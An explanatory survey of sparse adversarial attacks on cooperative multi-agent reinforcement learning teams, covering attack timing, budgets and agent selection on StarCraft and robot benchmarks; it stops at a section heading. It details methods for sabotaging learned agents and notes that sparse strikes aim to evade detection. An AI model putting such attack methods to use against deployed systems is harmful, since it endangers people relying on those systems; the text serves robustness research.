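# Sparse attacks on cooperative multi-agent teams: how few moments and how few compromised agents are enough

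## What is a sparse attack on a cooperative team?

A sparse attack on a cooperative team tries to make the whole team fail by interfering with a few of its members at a few moments. The teams are mostly groups of software agents that have learned to work together by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have built such teams to control traffic lights, fly swarms of small drones, keep the voltage steady on a power grid and fight battles in computer games. During training, the agents come to depend on one another, and usually all their teammates are doing their best. An attack tests how the team performs when one agent no longer does its best.

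### How a cooperative team learns

In the usual formal model, a task runs in time steps. At each step, every agent receives its own partial observation of the state of the world and chooses one action. The agents' combined actions determine what happens next and how much reward the team earns, which all the agents share. A complete run of the task is called an episode, and the agents learn to maximize the total reward over an episode, called the team reward.

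Agents that see different things have to act separately, but they can be trained together. Training normally takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can read the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. It matters for attacks because when one agent goes wrong during a real run, no central controller sees the full state and can correct it.

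Many teams in this literature choose their actions by Q-values. A Q-value is an agent's learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from an action, so an agent with estimates of 5, 3 and 1 for its three options takes the first. When agents share a reward, it is unclear what one agent's estimate should be, because the outcome depends on all of them. Value decomposition networks, an early answer, treat the team's value as the sum of the individual Q-values. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sum with a more flexible combination and became the standard target for attacks.

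QMIX has a network for each agent, which produces that agent's Q-values, and a mixing network, which combines the Q-values of the chosen actions into a team value $Q_{tot}$. The mixing can be complicated and can depend on the full state, under one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

QMIX keeps the mixing network's weights non-negative, so raising any agent's own Q-value never lowers the team value. If each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value, the team also picks the joint action with the highest team value. The agents therefore don't need the mixing network to choose actions after training.

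Rashid and colleagues showed QMIX's advantage over a plain sum in a small game for two agents. One agent first chooses which of two payoff tables the pair will play. The first table gives a reward of 7 whatever they do. The second gives 8 if both choose option B, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. The rewards in the second table can't be written as a sum of one number per agent. The summing method estimated that table's best outcome at 6.51, so it chose the first table and got 7. QMIX learned the correct values and got 8. However, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do in the same step.

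### The StarCraft benchmark

Most experiments on sparse attacks use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed radius, so it cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one. The game's built-in scripted AI controls the opposing army. Winning takes coordination, above all focus fire, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it dies, then move on to the next without wasting extra shots on it.

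An episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The win rate is the share of episodes the team wins. Agents earn the team reward for damage dealt, with bonuses for kills and for victory, so a team can lose every episode and still earn a fairly high reward. Rashid and colleagues scaled the reward so that a perfect episode scores 20.

The map names describe the armies, with m standing for Marine (infantry), s for Stalker (a long-range fighter), z for Zealot (a hand-to-hand fighter) and c for Colossus (a very large unit). Both sides have the same army on the five maps below. The step limits come from *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, a page in D4MARL's software documentation.

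| Map | Team | Agents | Step limit | One agent as a share of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines | 3 | 60 | 33% |
| 8m | 8 Marines | 8 | 120 | 12.5% |
| 25m | 25 Marines | 25 | 150 | 4% |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 5 | 120 | 20% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 9 | 180 | 11% |

The last column matters because one compromised agent is a third of the team on 3m but a twenty-fifth on 25m.

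### Ways of interfering

A compromised agent is a team member whose actions, observations or messages the attacker alters. The attacker leaves the remaining teammates alone.

In an action attack, the attacker replaces the agent's action. The most common method, which *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the standard formulation, is to substitute the action that has the lowest Q-value under the agent's own estimates. In an observation attack, the attacker alters what the agent sees, typically by adding a small disturbance to the numbers that describe its surroundings, so that the agent itself chooses a bad action. In a message attack, the attacker alters what teammates tell one another. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker that changes some of the messages reaching one agent.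 Message attacks require agents that communicate, and SMAC's units have no explicit communication channel during play.

An action attack assumes a more powerful attacker than an observation attack, because changing what an agent observes may not produce the action the attacker wants. Results for one kind of attack do not safely transfer to the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on robot, traffic and power-grid tasks and found that teams able to tolerate noise in every agent's actions could still fail when one agent's observations were noisy.

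Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the agents' internal networks and calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. Black-box attackers, who lack that access, usually train a stand-in copy of the team and look for attacks on it that may also fool the original, or else put a compromised agent on the team whose actions harm the team's performance. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach, with one fixed compromised agent. Attackers have come to need less knowledge over time. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack built from the agents' observations alone, for which data from as few as 1,000 steps of play can be enough.

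### The dense attack of 2020

This line of work began with a dense attack, which interferes with the chosen agent at every time step. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked the observations of one of the two Stalkers in a QMIX team on the map 2s3z.

The mixing network learns its values on the assumption that every agent will keep choosing its best action, so its estimates become unreliable once an agent misbehaves. This problem recurs throughout the subject, and it meant that Lin and colleagues could not rely on the action with the lowest value being the most harmful. They instead split the attack into two stages. In the first, which was black-box, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate adversarial policy to choose the Stalker actions that would reduce the team reward most. In the second, a white-box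 method searched at each time step for a small change to the Stalker's observation that would make its own network choose the harmful action.

The team reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate from 98.9% to 0%. (The results table gives 99.8% for the unattacked team, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The change to the observation was modest, totaling about 8.3 on average across 96 features that each range from −1 to 1. Controlling the Stalker's actions directly lowered the reward only slightly further, to 9.35. In the replays, the Stalker walks away from its team as the battle begins, hides until its side has nearly lost, then wanders into enemy range and dies.

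Most of the collapse came from losing a useful Stalker in an even five-against-five fight. When Lin and colleagues made the Stalker act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games, and when the Stalker always took the action with the lowest Q-value, the team won 1%. The trained saboteur accounted for the last few percentage points of the collapse. A dense attack on a small team shows that the team can't make up for a lost member, but it gives little information about which moments mattered.

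The same paper hinted, though, that acting badly at only some moments could be enough. The search for a misleading observation sometimes failed when the harmful action looked far worse to the Stalker than its preferred one. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the adversary's training that steered it away from such hard targets. They reasoned that the Stalker had to act as badly as possible only at the steps that mattered, not at every step.

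### From dense to sparse

In *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Zhang (2022) call an attack sparse in two senses: it can target few agents, and it can target them at few time steps.

Their motive is practical. A machine that fails all the time gets replaced, and a spy who sabotages the team at every turn gets caught, so the failures that persist in the real world are likely to be occasional. *Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same case, arguing that attacks lasting a whole episode are easy to detect. The argument is sensible, but Hu and Zhang don't test it. They measure games lost and steps attacked, and don't run a detector. Standen and colleagues list three things that make a message attack detectable: the number of attacked steps, the size of each change, and the number of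 messages affected. Even an attack on a single step might be detectable if, for example, it makes a Marine turn and run in mid-battle.

Hu and Zhang write the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation problem. Suppose a team has $n$ agents, of which the attacker controls a set $K$. Let $a^*_{i,t}$ be the action that agent $i$ would have taken at step $t$ if left alone. The attacker chooses actions for the agents in $K$ so as to solve

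$$\min_{a_K}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,\, a_{K,t},\, a^*_{-K,t})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in K}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[a_{i,t} \neq a^*_{i,t}\big] \le N$$

The left-hand side is the expected team reward when the attacker chooses the compromised agents' actions and the remaining teammates ($-K$) act as trained. The right-hand side counts each time a compromised agent's action differs from the one it would have chosen itself, and caps that count at $N$, the attacker's budget. Leaving an agent to its own choice uses none of the budget, so the attacker can save it for as long as it likes.

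In their experiments, Hu and Zhang replaced the cap with a penalty, $\lambda$, for each action the attacker changed. The attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the team's reward, minus $\lambda$ times the number of actions it changed, so it learns to weigh damage against the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack sparser. On 3m, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 cut the attacked steps from about 4.3 per episode to about 3.5. These counts are averages observed after training, and individual episodes can exceed them because the penalty does not set a hard limit.

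### Counting the budget

Budgets from different experiments need a common unit. The smallest thing an attacker can spend is an agent-step, one agent at one time step. If an attack covers $k$ of $n$ agents during $m$ of an episode's $T$ steps, it uses $km$ agent-steps out of $nT$, and the agent-step share is

$$\frac{k}{n} \times \frac{m}{T}$$

If an attack hits one of eight agents at 4 of 40 steps, its share is 1/8 × 4/40 = 1.25%, or 4 of 320 agent-steps. The dense attack by Lin and colleagues hits one of five agents at every step, so its share is 20%, sixteen times as much. When an attack hits different agents at different numbers of steps, the share is the total number of attacked agent-steps divided by $nT$.

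The share is convenient but can mislead, because the attack itself changes $T$. In Hu and Zhang's results on 3m, their attacker changed one Marine's actions at about 4.3 steps, and the battle ended in about 23. A rival method, which learned only when to strike and always used the lowest-valued action, needed 4.0 steps, but its battles lasted about 40. Both reduced the win rate to zero with nearly the same number of interventions, yet the agent-step share is 6.1% for the first and 3.3% for the second, because the team facing Hu and Zhang's attack died faster. Dead units cause a smaller distortion that lowers the share. They can do nothing in SMAC, so late in a lost battle the denominator includes many agent-steps that no attacker could have used. It is safer to report the raw count alongside the share.

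Neither figure measures how many different agents the attacker had to reach. Hu and Zhang fix the compromised agents in advance. Lin and colleagues do too, arguing that an intruder in a distributed system might realistically gain access to one node but not all of them. In Standen and colleagues' attack, the attacker tampers with one agent's messages at a time but chooses that agent based on the current state, so it can target a different agent at each attacked step.

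Suppose again that an attacker strikes a team of eight at 4 steps out of 40, one agent each time. It could hit the same Marine four times or four Marines once each. Both attacks affect 1.25% of agent-steps, and both could accurately be described as attacking "one agent" at a time. But the first needs only one compromised Marine, while the second needs access to every Marine it might strike, which could be all eight. The second kind of attack has more options at every step, so it should do at least as much damage with the same number of agent-steps, though it requires a much stronger assumption about access.

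## How does an attacker decide when to strike?

Suppose an attacker can interfere with one agent at 4 of an episode's 40 steps. The attacker then has 91,390 possible sets of steps to choose from, or $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) if the number of strikes isn't fixed. Ranking the steps individually isn't enough, because each strike changes the situation for the next. Researchers first studied this problem with a single agent playing a video game, and the timing methods used against teams grew out of that work.

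### The gap rule

The first attacks on game-playing agents altered every frame the agent saw. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) argued that most of those alterations were wasted. (This Lin is not the one who led the 2020 attack on the Stalker.) In the table-tennis game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm while the ball is far away. In their example, an attack at step 25, when the ball was still distant, did not affect the score. An attack at step 84, as the ball arrived, made the paddle move down instead of up, and the agent missed.

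They wrote the problem as a yes-or-no choice at every step with a cap on the number of yeses, found it too hard to solve directly, and settled for a rule of thumb based on the agent's own preferences. Many agents assign each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi(s,a)$. The rule measures the gap between the most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a),$$

and the attacker strikes whenever $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. If the agent is nearly indifferent, any action will do and a strike achieves little. If it strongly prefers one action, that action probably matters. For agents that produce Q-values, Lin, Hong and colleagues first convert the values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives larger values larger shares. With two actions, a Q-value difference of 2 becomes a gap of 0.76, and a difference of 1 becomes 0.46.

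At each chosen step, the attacker changed the image very slightly so that the agent took its least preferred action. Over five Atari games, striking at 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as striking at all of them, though a quarter of an episode is still a lot of interference. The attacker cannot directly set the number of strikes. Raising the threshold $\beta$ makes strikes rarer, but the attacker has to try a threshold to learn how many strikes it produces.

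Other attacks choose their moments using the agent's estimate of its future reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method by Kos and Song that strikes when this estimate is high. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) uses an attack that strikes when the estimate is low, on the grounds that a running robot with poor prospects may be about to fall. Each rule makes sense for some tasks, which suggests that the level of the estimate is a poor general guide to when an agent is vulnerable, whereas the gap at least measures whether the choice of action matters.

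The simplest schedule is to strike every $n$ frames. Kos and Song tried this too, and needed about 120 attacked frames per episode to hurt the agent. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their world, still uses this schedule to test whether occasional disturbances build up in the agent's memory.

### Looking ahead

The gap rule takes no account of what happens after the current step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built two attacks that do. The one they call the critical point attack is a search. The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Then, at every step of the real episode, the attacker

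1. predicts where the agent will be $M$ steps from now if left alone;
2. predicts where it would be after each possible sequence of $N$ forced actions, with the agent choosing for itself once the forced actions end;
3. scores how far each outcome departs from the undisturbed one, using a hand-written measure of danger;
4. strikes if the worst departure exceeds a threshold, and otherwise moves on and repeats the search.

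In the racing simulator TORCS, the danger measure was the car's distance from the middle of the road. One forced steering action was enough ($N=1$), and its effect showed after about three steps ($M=3$). In one run, the search found no worthwhile strike at step 36, but at step 64 it found a steering angle that would put the car in serious danger by step 67. The predictions of which strikes would cause a crash were right 81.5% of the time.

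Sun and colleagues' other attack, the antagonist, is a second agent trained by reinforcement learning, whose reward is the negative of the original agent's reward. It needs neither a prediction model nor a danger measure. At each step it decides whether to strike and which action to force, and a counter stops it once it has used its budget. They trained separate antagonists for budgets from one to five strikes.

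| Task | Gap rule | Look-ahead search | Learned antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 steps (9.0%) | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Breakout | 5 steps (4.5%) | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| TORCS racing | about 80 steps (20%) | 1 step (0.25%) | not tested |
| Four simulated robots | cannot be applied | not tested | 1 to 5 steps |

The gap rule did not apply to the robots because it compares the most and least preferred actions in a list, and the robots' actions are continuous quantities.

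Sun and colleagues compare these results with the 25% of 2017, but their own measurements of the gap rule are the better comparison. The gap rule needed 5 or 6 strikes on the two Atari games, so the reduction there is about threefold. The percentages also imply that the attacks were measured over only about 67 steps in Pong and 111 in Breakout, so the counts seem to cover a single point or life. Winning a whole game of Pong against the agent would take many more than two strikes.

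In TORCS, the gap rule mostly picked steps on the straight, where the agent earns reward quickly and so has strong preferences. The search picked steps near a corner, where the car is unstable and one wrong turn of the wheel causes a crash. An agent can strongly prefer an action because it has a lot to gain from it, even when it could easily recover from a single mistake.

### Two counterexamples

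In TORCS, the gap rule failed because the agent's preferences were a poor measure of danger. Hu and Zhang showed that the rule can fail even when the agent's Q-values are exactly right. Their first example is a game tree with two actions at each step, a different ending for each sequence of actions, and a reward only at the end. The best ending is worth 50, and the trained agent always reaches it when it isn't attacked.

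Two points on the agent's path matter, A and then B. If the agent takes the wrong action at A, the best ending it can still reach is worth 48. If it takes the wrong action at B, the best ending it can still reach is worth 49, but the route there passes through a last decision, C, where the wrong action gives −100. All the other endings are worth between 0 and 47.

| Point | Q-value of the agent's choice | Q-value of the other action | Gap | Worst ending after a strike here, with a second strike allowed |
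|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0 or more |
| B | 50 | 49 | 1 | −100 |
| C (reached only through B) | 49 | −100 | 149 | already −100 |

With two strikes, the best plan is to hit B and then C, which takes the return from 50 to −100. No threshold produces that plan, because A comes before B and has a larger gap. Any threshold low enough to trigger a strike at B triggers one at A first, which sends the agent down a branch with no trap. B has the smallest gap on the agent's path, since a wrong turn lowers the return by 2 at A and by at least 3 everywhere else. The huge gap at C doesn't help, because the agent reaches C only if the attacker has already struck at B.

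The second example concerns which action to force. The game now has three actions per step, and at the crucial point their Q-values are 50, 49 and 48. Attackers who choose their moments carefully often still force the action with the lowest Q-value, here 48. That action leads to nothing worse than 0, while the action valued at 49 can lead to the −100. An attacker who always forces the lowest-valued action therefore misses the worst outcome, even when striking at the right moment.

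Both failures arise because a Q-value measures the reward that follows if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, whereas an attacker with strikes left plans to interfere again. Hu and Zhang point out that forcing the action with the lowest Q-value lowers the maximum reward the agent can still earn but doesn't necessarily lower the minimum.

Writing out the attacker's own problem shows where the trouble starts. Let $W_k(s)$ be the lowest final return the attacker can force from state $s$ with $k$ strikes left. For a game like this one, with no chance events and a reward only at the end,

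$$W_k(s) = \min\Big\{\, W_k(s_{a^*}),\; \min_{a \ne a^*} W_{k-1}(s_a) \Big\}$$

where $a^*$ is the agent's own choice and $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$. The first term is the result of waiting and the second the result of striking now. With one strike left, the second term contains $W_0$, the return when the agent is left alone afterwards, and that is just the Q-value. So for a single strike Q-values give the right answer, and the step with the largest difference is the best one to hit. From two strikes on, the term contains $W_1$, which can be far below the Q-value. At B, the Q-value of the wrong action is 49 and $W_1$ is −100.

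A search like Sun and colleagues' looks only a few steps ahead, so it would find the trap only if C fell within those steps. In a long game, B could come dozens of steps before C.

The examples are built to make the rule fail, but Hu and Zhang also ran it on trained QMIX teams. On 3m, with a threshold of 0.25, the gap rule struck one Marine at 15.7 steps per episode, and the team still won 27% of its battles. Raising the threshold to 0.258 cut the strikes to 12.5 per episode, and the team won 41%. Learning only the timing brought the win rate to zero with about four strikes.

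QMIX combines the agents' Q-values with weights that change with the state, so a difference of 1 in an agent's Q-values at one step may mean a larger loss to the team than a difference of 2 at another. This may be part of why Hu and Zhang's thresholds ranged from 0.005 on one map to about 0.25 on another.

### Learning the timing, and its price

Learning avoids the problem because the attacker estimates its future reward, including reward from strikes it has yet to make. In the first tree, with Hu and Zhang's penalty of $\lambda$ per strike, the attacker scores −50 if it does nothing and $100 - 2\lambda$ if it strikes at B and C. So for any penalty below 75, a fully trained attacker learns that the strike at B is worth making, although that strike alone loses the agent only one point. Trial and error can find this plan because the agent walks to C on its own after a strike at B. In a 40-step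 version of the game, there are only 780 pairs of steps to try.

This works because the agent under attack has stopped learning, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows formally that attacking a fixed policy is itself an ordinary decision process. An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can compute the best attack by planning, and one who knows neither can learn it by playing repeatedly against the same agent. Under a strict budget, the best choice also depends on how many strikes remain, a complication that Hu and Zhang's penalty avoids.

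The learned methods do most of their computation before the attack begins. The gap rule needs no training, only one pass through the agent's network per step. Sun and colleagues' prediction model needed about 20 million frames of training data and a hand-written danger measure for each task. In TORCS, the attacker then had to compare 200 steering angles at every step. For the simulated robots, each antagonist trained for 8 million frames. Hu and Zhang trained their attackers with the same settings as the QMIX team, five times for each penalty, so one run takes roughly as much computation as training the team did. All of this training requires a simulator in which the attacker can practice as many times as it needs before the real attack.

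Training doesn't guarantee the best attack, either. Forcing one of the Stalkers on 1c3s5z to take its lowest-valued action at every step left the team winning 78% of its battles, slightly less than against any of Hu and Zhang's trained attackers. A perfect attacker facing a negligible penalty should usually do at least as well as that simple rule, but theirs were trained to lower the team's reward, which doesn't exactly track its win rate.

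Recent work on control systems shows more clearly when learning helps an attacker. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) jam a controller's signal so that the machine keeps applying the last command it received. Their greedy attacker jams whenever it predicts that the machine will be further from balance one step later. Their learned attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for jamming. On a pendulum, which has only two state variables, the two performed about equally well. On a simulated quadrotor with a standard controller, the learned attacker caused a crash in every episode. The greedy attacker failed to cause one in 42% of episodes and needed about 2.7 times as much jamming when it succeeded.

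Haroon and colleagues deliberately left the learned attacker free to jam when the one-step prediction showed no harm, because near the balance point such jams are needed to push the machine out. Those jams play the same role as the strike at B. Surprisingly, the learned attacker jammed from the first instant in one unbroken block on the pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole, and it typically began almost as early on the quadrotor. A machine that drifts when left uncontrolled recovers during any pause in the jamming, so strikes do more damage when bunched together. The best timing depends on whether the damage from one strike lasts until the next, as it does in SMAC battles, where a dead unit stays dead, but not with a hovering drone.

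### Linking the strikes over time

If strikes work in combination, the attacker should also design each one with the earlier ones in mind. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer takes the recent sequence of states, actions and disturbances and generates the next disturbance to the agent's observation. It processes the last 5, 10 and 20 steps separately and combines the results, so that it can both disrupt the current decision and continue a longer plan.

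The network learns from 40,000 recorded attacks. A fifth of them come from the gap rule, and the rest from other simple attacks and from random noise. Since most of these are mediocre, He and colleagues estimate the advantage $A$ of each disturbance, meaning how much more effective it was than would be expected in that situation. They then shrink it to

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + k|A|}$$

which can never exceed $1/k$ in size, so that a wild overestimate in an unfamiliar state can't dominate. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a disturbance to match it.

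This attack strikes at every step, so it addresses how strikes should build on one another but not when to make them. Its memory clearly matters. Against a one-legged hopping robot, the full version cut the agent's reward to 118, while a version limited to the last five steps left it at 583. In a football simulator, simpler attacks mostly made the player lose the ball, whereas this one tended to make him pass it to an opponent.

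In the Atari game Breakout, unattacked agents scored between 356 and 427. The new attack cut the scores of four kinds of agent to between 6 and 8, while the gap rule cut them to between 44 and 58. When the attacker had to practise on stand-in agents, the scores were 20 to 28 under the new attack and 68 to 70 under the gap rule. The difference between the two settings is clearest in Pong. With full access to the agents, disturbing every frame worked about as well as the new attack. With stand-ins, the agents still scored 18 to 20 out of a possible 21 under the gap rule, while the new attack pushed them to between −16 and −19.

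These comparisons favour the new attack because it is allowed to strike at every step and the gap rule is not. The Qbert scores also need care, because every method's black-box scores are identical to its white-box scores, and the new attack's black-box scores are roughly ten times higher in another table of the same paper. The Breakout and Pong scores don't have that problem.

He and colleagues also ran detectors on the altered observations, which bears on the claim that well-timed attacks are hard to notice. In Pong, one detector flagged 45% of the new attack's altered frames and 69% of the gap rule's. If detections were independent across frames, the detector would flag at least one of two gap-rule strikes about 90% of the time. Making few strikes therefore doesn't protect an attacker if each one is conspicuous, though the detector's usefulness also depends on how often it flags untouched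 frames.

He and colleagues ran one test on a cooperative team, repeating the 2020 set-up in which one Stalker is attacked on 2s3z. Averaged over ten runs, their attack lowered both team reward and win rate more than five recent single-agent attacks did. It also lowered the reward more than the specialised 2020 attack, though they don't claim the same for the win rate. They show these results only in a chart, and they don't name the gap rule among the attacks they compare theirs with. Their attack probably had little room to improve on the earlier one, since the team had already lost nearly every battle when the Stalker acted at random.

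## Which agents are worth compromising?

In the attacks on StarCraft teams described so far, the compromised agent was fixed in advance. In a team of three Marines, there are three ways to pick one. In a team of 25, an attacker who can compromise five agents has 53,130 possible sets to choose from. With 100 agents out of 1,000, there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ sets, too many to try.

### Why the choice is hard

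Even 53,130 sets are too many to score, because scoring each one takes a lot of computation. The damage a set of agents can do depends on what the attacker makes them do. Five Marines who stand still may hurt the team much less than five who have learned to get in the others' way. To score a set fairly, the attacker has to find the worst behaviour its members could learn, which normally means training them by reinforcement learning. At one hour per set, scoring every set of five would take six years of machine time.

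Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{K \subseteq N,\ |K| = k}\ \min_{\pi_\alpha}\ J(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\beta)$$

Here $K$ is a set of $k$ agents from the team $N$, $\pi_\alpha$ is the behaviour the attacker trains for them, $\pi_\beta$ is the trained behaviour that the other teammates keep following, and $J$ is the expected team reward. Finding the inner minimum is a full learning problem, and finding the outer one requires solving that problem for every set $K$. The attacker controls the chosen agents at every step, so it does not have to choose when to attack.

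Li and colleagues prove that the outer problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof starts from maximum coverage, a known NP-hard problem: given overlapping groups of items, choose the $k$ groups that together contain the most distinct items. They make each group an agent, give the team a point per item, and let compromising an agent destroy all the items in its group. The most damaging $k$ agents are then the $k$ groups that cover the most items, so an efficient algorithm for finding those agents would also solve maximum coverage efficiently. The compromised agents in this construction have nothing to learn, so the difficulty comes entirely from the overlaps between groups.

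An attacker who ranks agents by the damage each does alone and takes the top two can get the wrong pair. Suppose agent A holds items 1 to 4, agent B holds 1, 2 and 5, and agent C holds 3, 4 and 6, and compromising an agent destroys the items it holds. Compromising A alone destroys four items, while compromising B or C alone destroys three. But A with either B or C destroys five items, and B and C together destroy all six.

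Two agents may also be able to do the same job. The job then goes undone only if the team loses both, so ranking agents individually puts both at the bottom. *MAStrike* (2026), which studies attacks on teams of language-model agents, found something similar outside games, where agents with high individual importance did not necessarily form a strong coalition.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problem may be easier for real teams. For maximum coverage, adding the best remaining group at each round reaches at least 63% of the optimum. But that guarantee requires each addition to matter less as the set grows. Agents who back each other up violate this condition.

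### Selection in small teams

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, introduced what they describe as the first strategy for selecting which agents to attack. Their teams are simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents. A four-legged "ant" has one agent per leg, for example, and a running "cheetah" can have one per joint. The attacker alters the agents' observations, as follows:

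1. It trains a model that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the agents' actions.
2. It picks a failure state, such as zero forward speed, or simply the state that followed the lowest reward in the recorded data.
3. At each step, it searches for small changes to the observations that would make the predicted next state as close as possible to the failure state.

Pham and colleagues first give each agent an on-off switch to mark whether it is attacked, and require exactly $n_v$ to be on. Searching over switches is slow, so they replace them with weights between 0 and 1, produced by a small neural network. The attacker adjusts the weights and the disturbances together by gradient descent, then disturbs only the $n_v$ agents with the largest weights. It repeats this choice at every step.

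On the six-joint cheetah, this selection reduced the team's reward by 33% more than attacking a fixed agent and 80% more than attacking a random one. It also did 35% more damage than a greedy method that tried every possible set at each step and kept the one whose predicted next state was closest to failure. The greedy method's weaker result is odd, because both methods aim at the same one-step target and the greedy one examines every set. Closeness to the failure state one step ahead is probably a poor guide to the reward lost over a whole episode because, like the gap rule, it doesn't account for later steps.

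Pham and colleagues also varied the number of compromised agents, without using the selection method. With one of the ant's legs compromised, their attack removed 66% more reward on average than a version of the 2020 Stalker attack adapted to robots. With two legs compromised and smaller disturbances, the margin was 68%. In a simple particle world with three agents, the attack did barely better than random noise when it disturbed two of them. It had a clear lead only when it disturbed all three.

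Six joints give at most 20 sets of any one size, so choosing which joints to compromise was a small enough problem that the greedy method could try every set.

*Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) introduces RTCA, an attack on StarCraft teams that chooses the agents and their worst actions together. It uses differential evolution, a search that improves a population of guesses. Each of its 400 guesses lists the agents to attack and an action for each. To make a new guess, the search takes one existing guess, adds half the difference between two others, and mixes the result with the guess it might replace. It keeps whichever of the two has the lower predicted team value. The attacker then changes the chosen agents' observations by at most 0.1 per feature to push those agents towards the chosen actions.

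All of this depends on a good estimate of the team's value when some agents act badly. QMIX's mixing network isn't trained to give one, so Zhou and Liu trained a new value network on games in which the team sometimes acted at random. Against QMIX teams, the new network helped the attacker less than expected. With one agent compromised, the original mixing network worked about as well on 2s3z and 3s6z and slightly better on 8m, though clearly worse on 3s5z. The new network helped much more against teams trained with plain sums of Q-values. On 2s3z, such a team won 87% of its battles when the attacker relied on the sum and 52% when the attacker used the new network.

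The table gives the win rates of QMIX teams. Three of Zhou and Liu's maps have eight or nine agents, and 2s3z has five. "Strongest rival" is the best of the other attacks on each map. Those attacks all hit a new random choice of agents at every step.

| Map | No attack | One agent: strongest rival | One agent: RTCA | Two agents: strongest rival | Two agents: RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 97% | 77% | 84% | 42% | 29% |
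| 2s3z | 97% | 65% | 52% | 10% | 10% |
| 3s5z | 90% | 65% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 3s6z | 90% | 48% | 35% | 6% | 6% |

Careful selection helped most when one agent on a mixed team was compromised. On 8m, where all the Marines do the same job, random selection did slightly better, but the difference was about two of the 32 battles per entry. With two agents compromised, several of the attacks won nearly every time, so their results are too close to rank.

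The search is also more elaborate than it needs to be when only one agent is compromised. A Marine on 8m has at most 14 actions (four moves, stopping, doing nothing, and shooting one of eight enemies), so there are at most 112 combinations of agent and action. The attacker could check all of them with fewer evaluations than the search uses to score its first 400 guesses. With two compromised agents there are up to 5,488 combinations, and the evolutionary search starts to save evaluations.

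RTCA was compared with attacks that switch between random agents, which have the weakness that they never build on their own earlier damage. Random choice did worse than a fixed agent in Pham and colleagues' experiments, but Zhou and Liu did not include a fixed agent in their comparisons. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did, in an experiment that attacked one agent at every step on the 8m map. The team won 25% and 32% of its battles under two attacks on a fixed agent, 17% under an evolutionary search similar to RTCA's, and none under a selector trained by reinforcement learning. The learned selector's advantage was smaller on a map with 27 Marines against 30, where the team won 28% of its battles under the selector and 31% under the evolutionary search.

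An attacker can also rank agents before attacking any of them. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues define an agent's importance as the reward the team would lose if that agent acted at random. They train a second set of networks to randomize the actions of as many agents as possible at each step while keeping the reward unchanged, and they treat the agents left alone as the important ones. On 8m, adding noise to the top-ranked agent's observations reduced the team's reward by 1.43 points out of 20, compared with 0.53 when the ranking came from the agents' Q-values. With 27 Marines, a size at which an attacker most needs a ranking, three rival rankings did about as badly as picking agents at random, or worse.

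### Predicting damage without training an attacker

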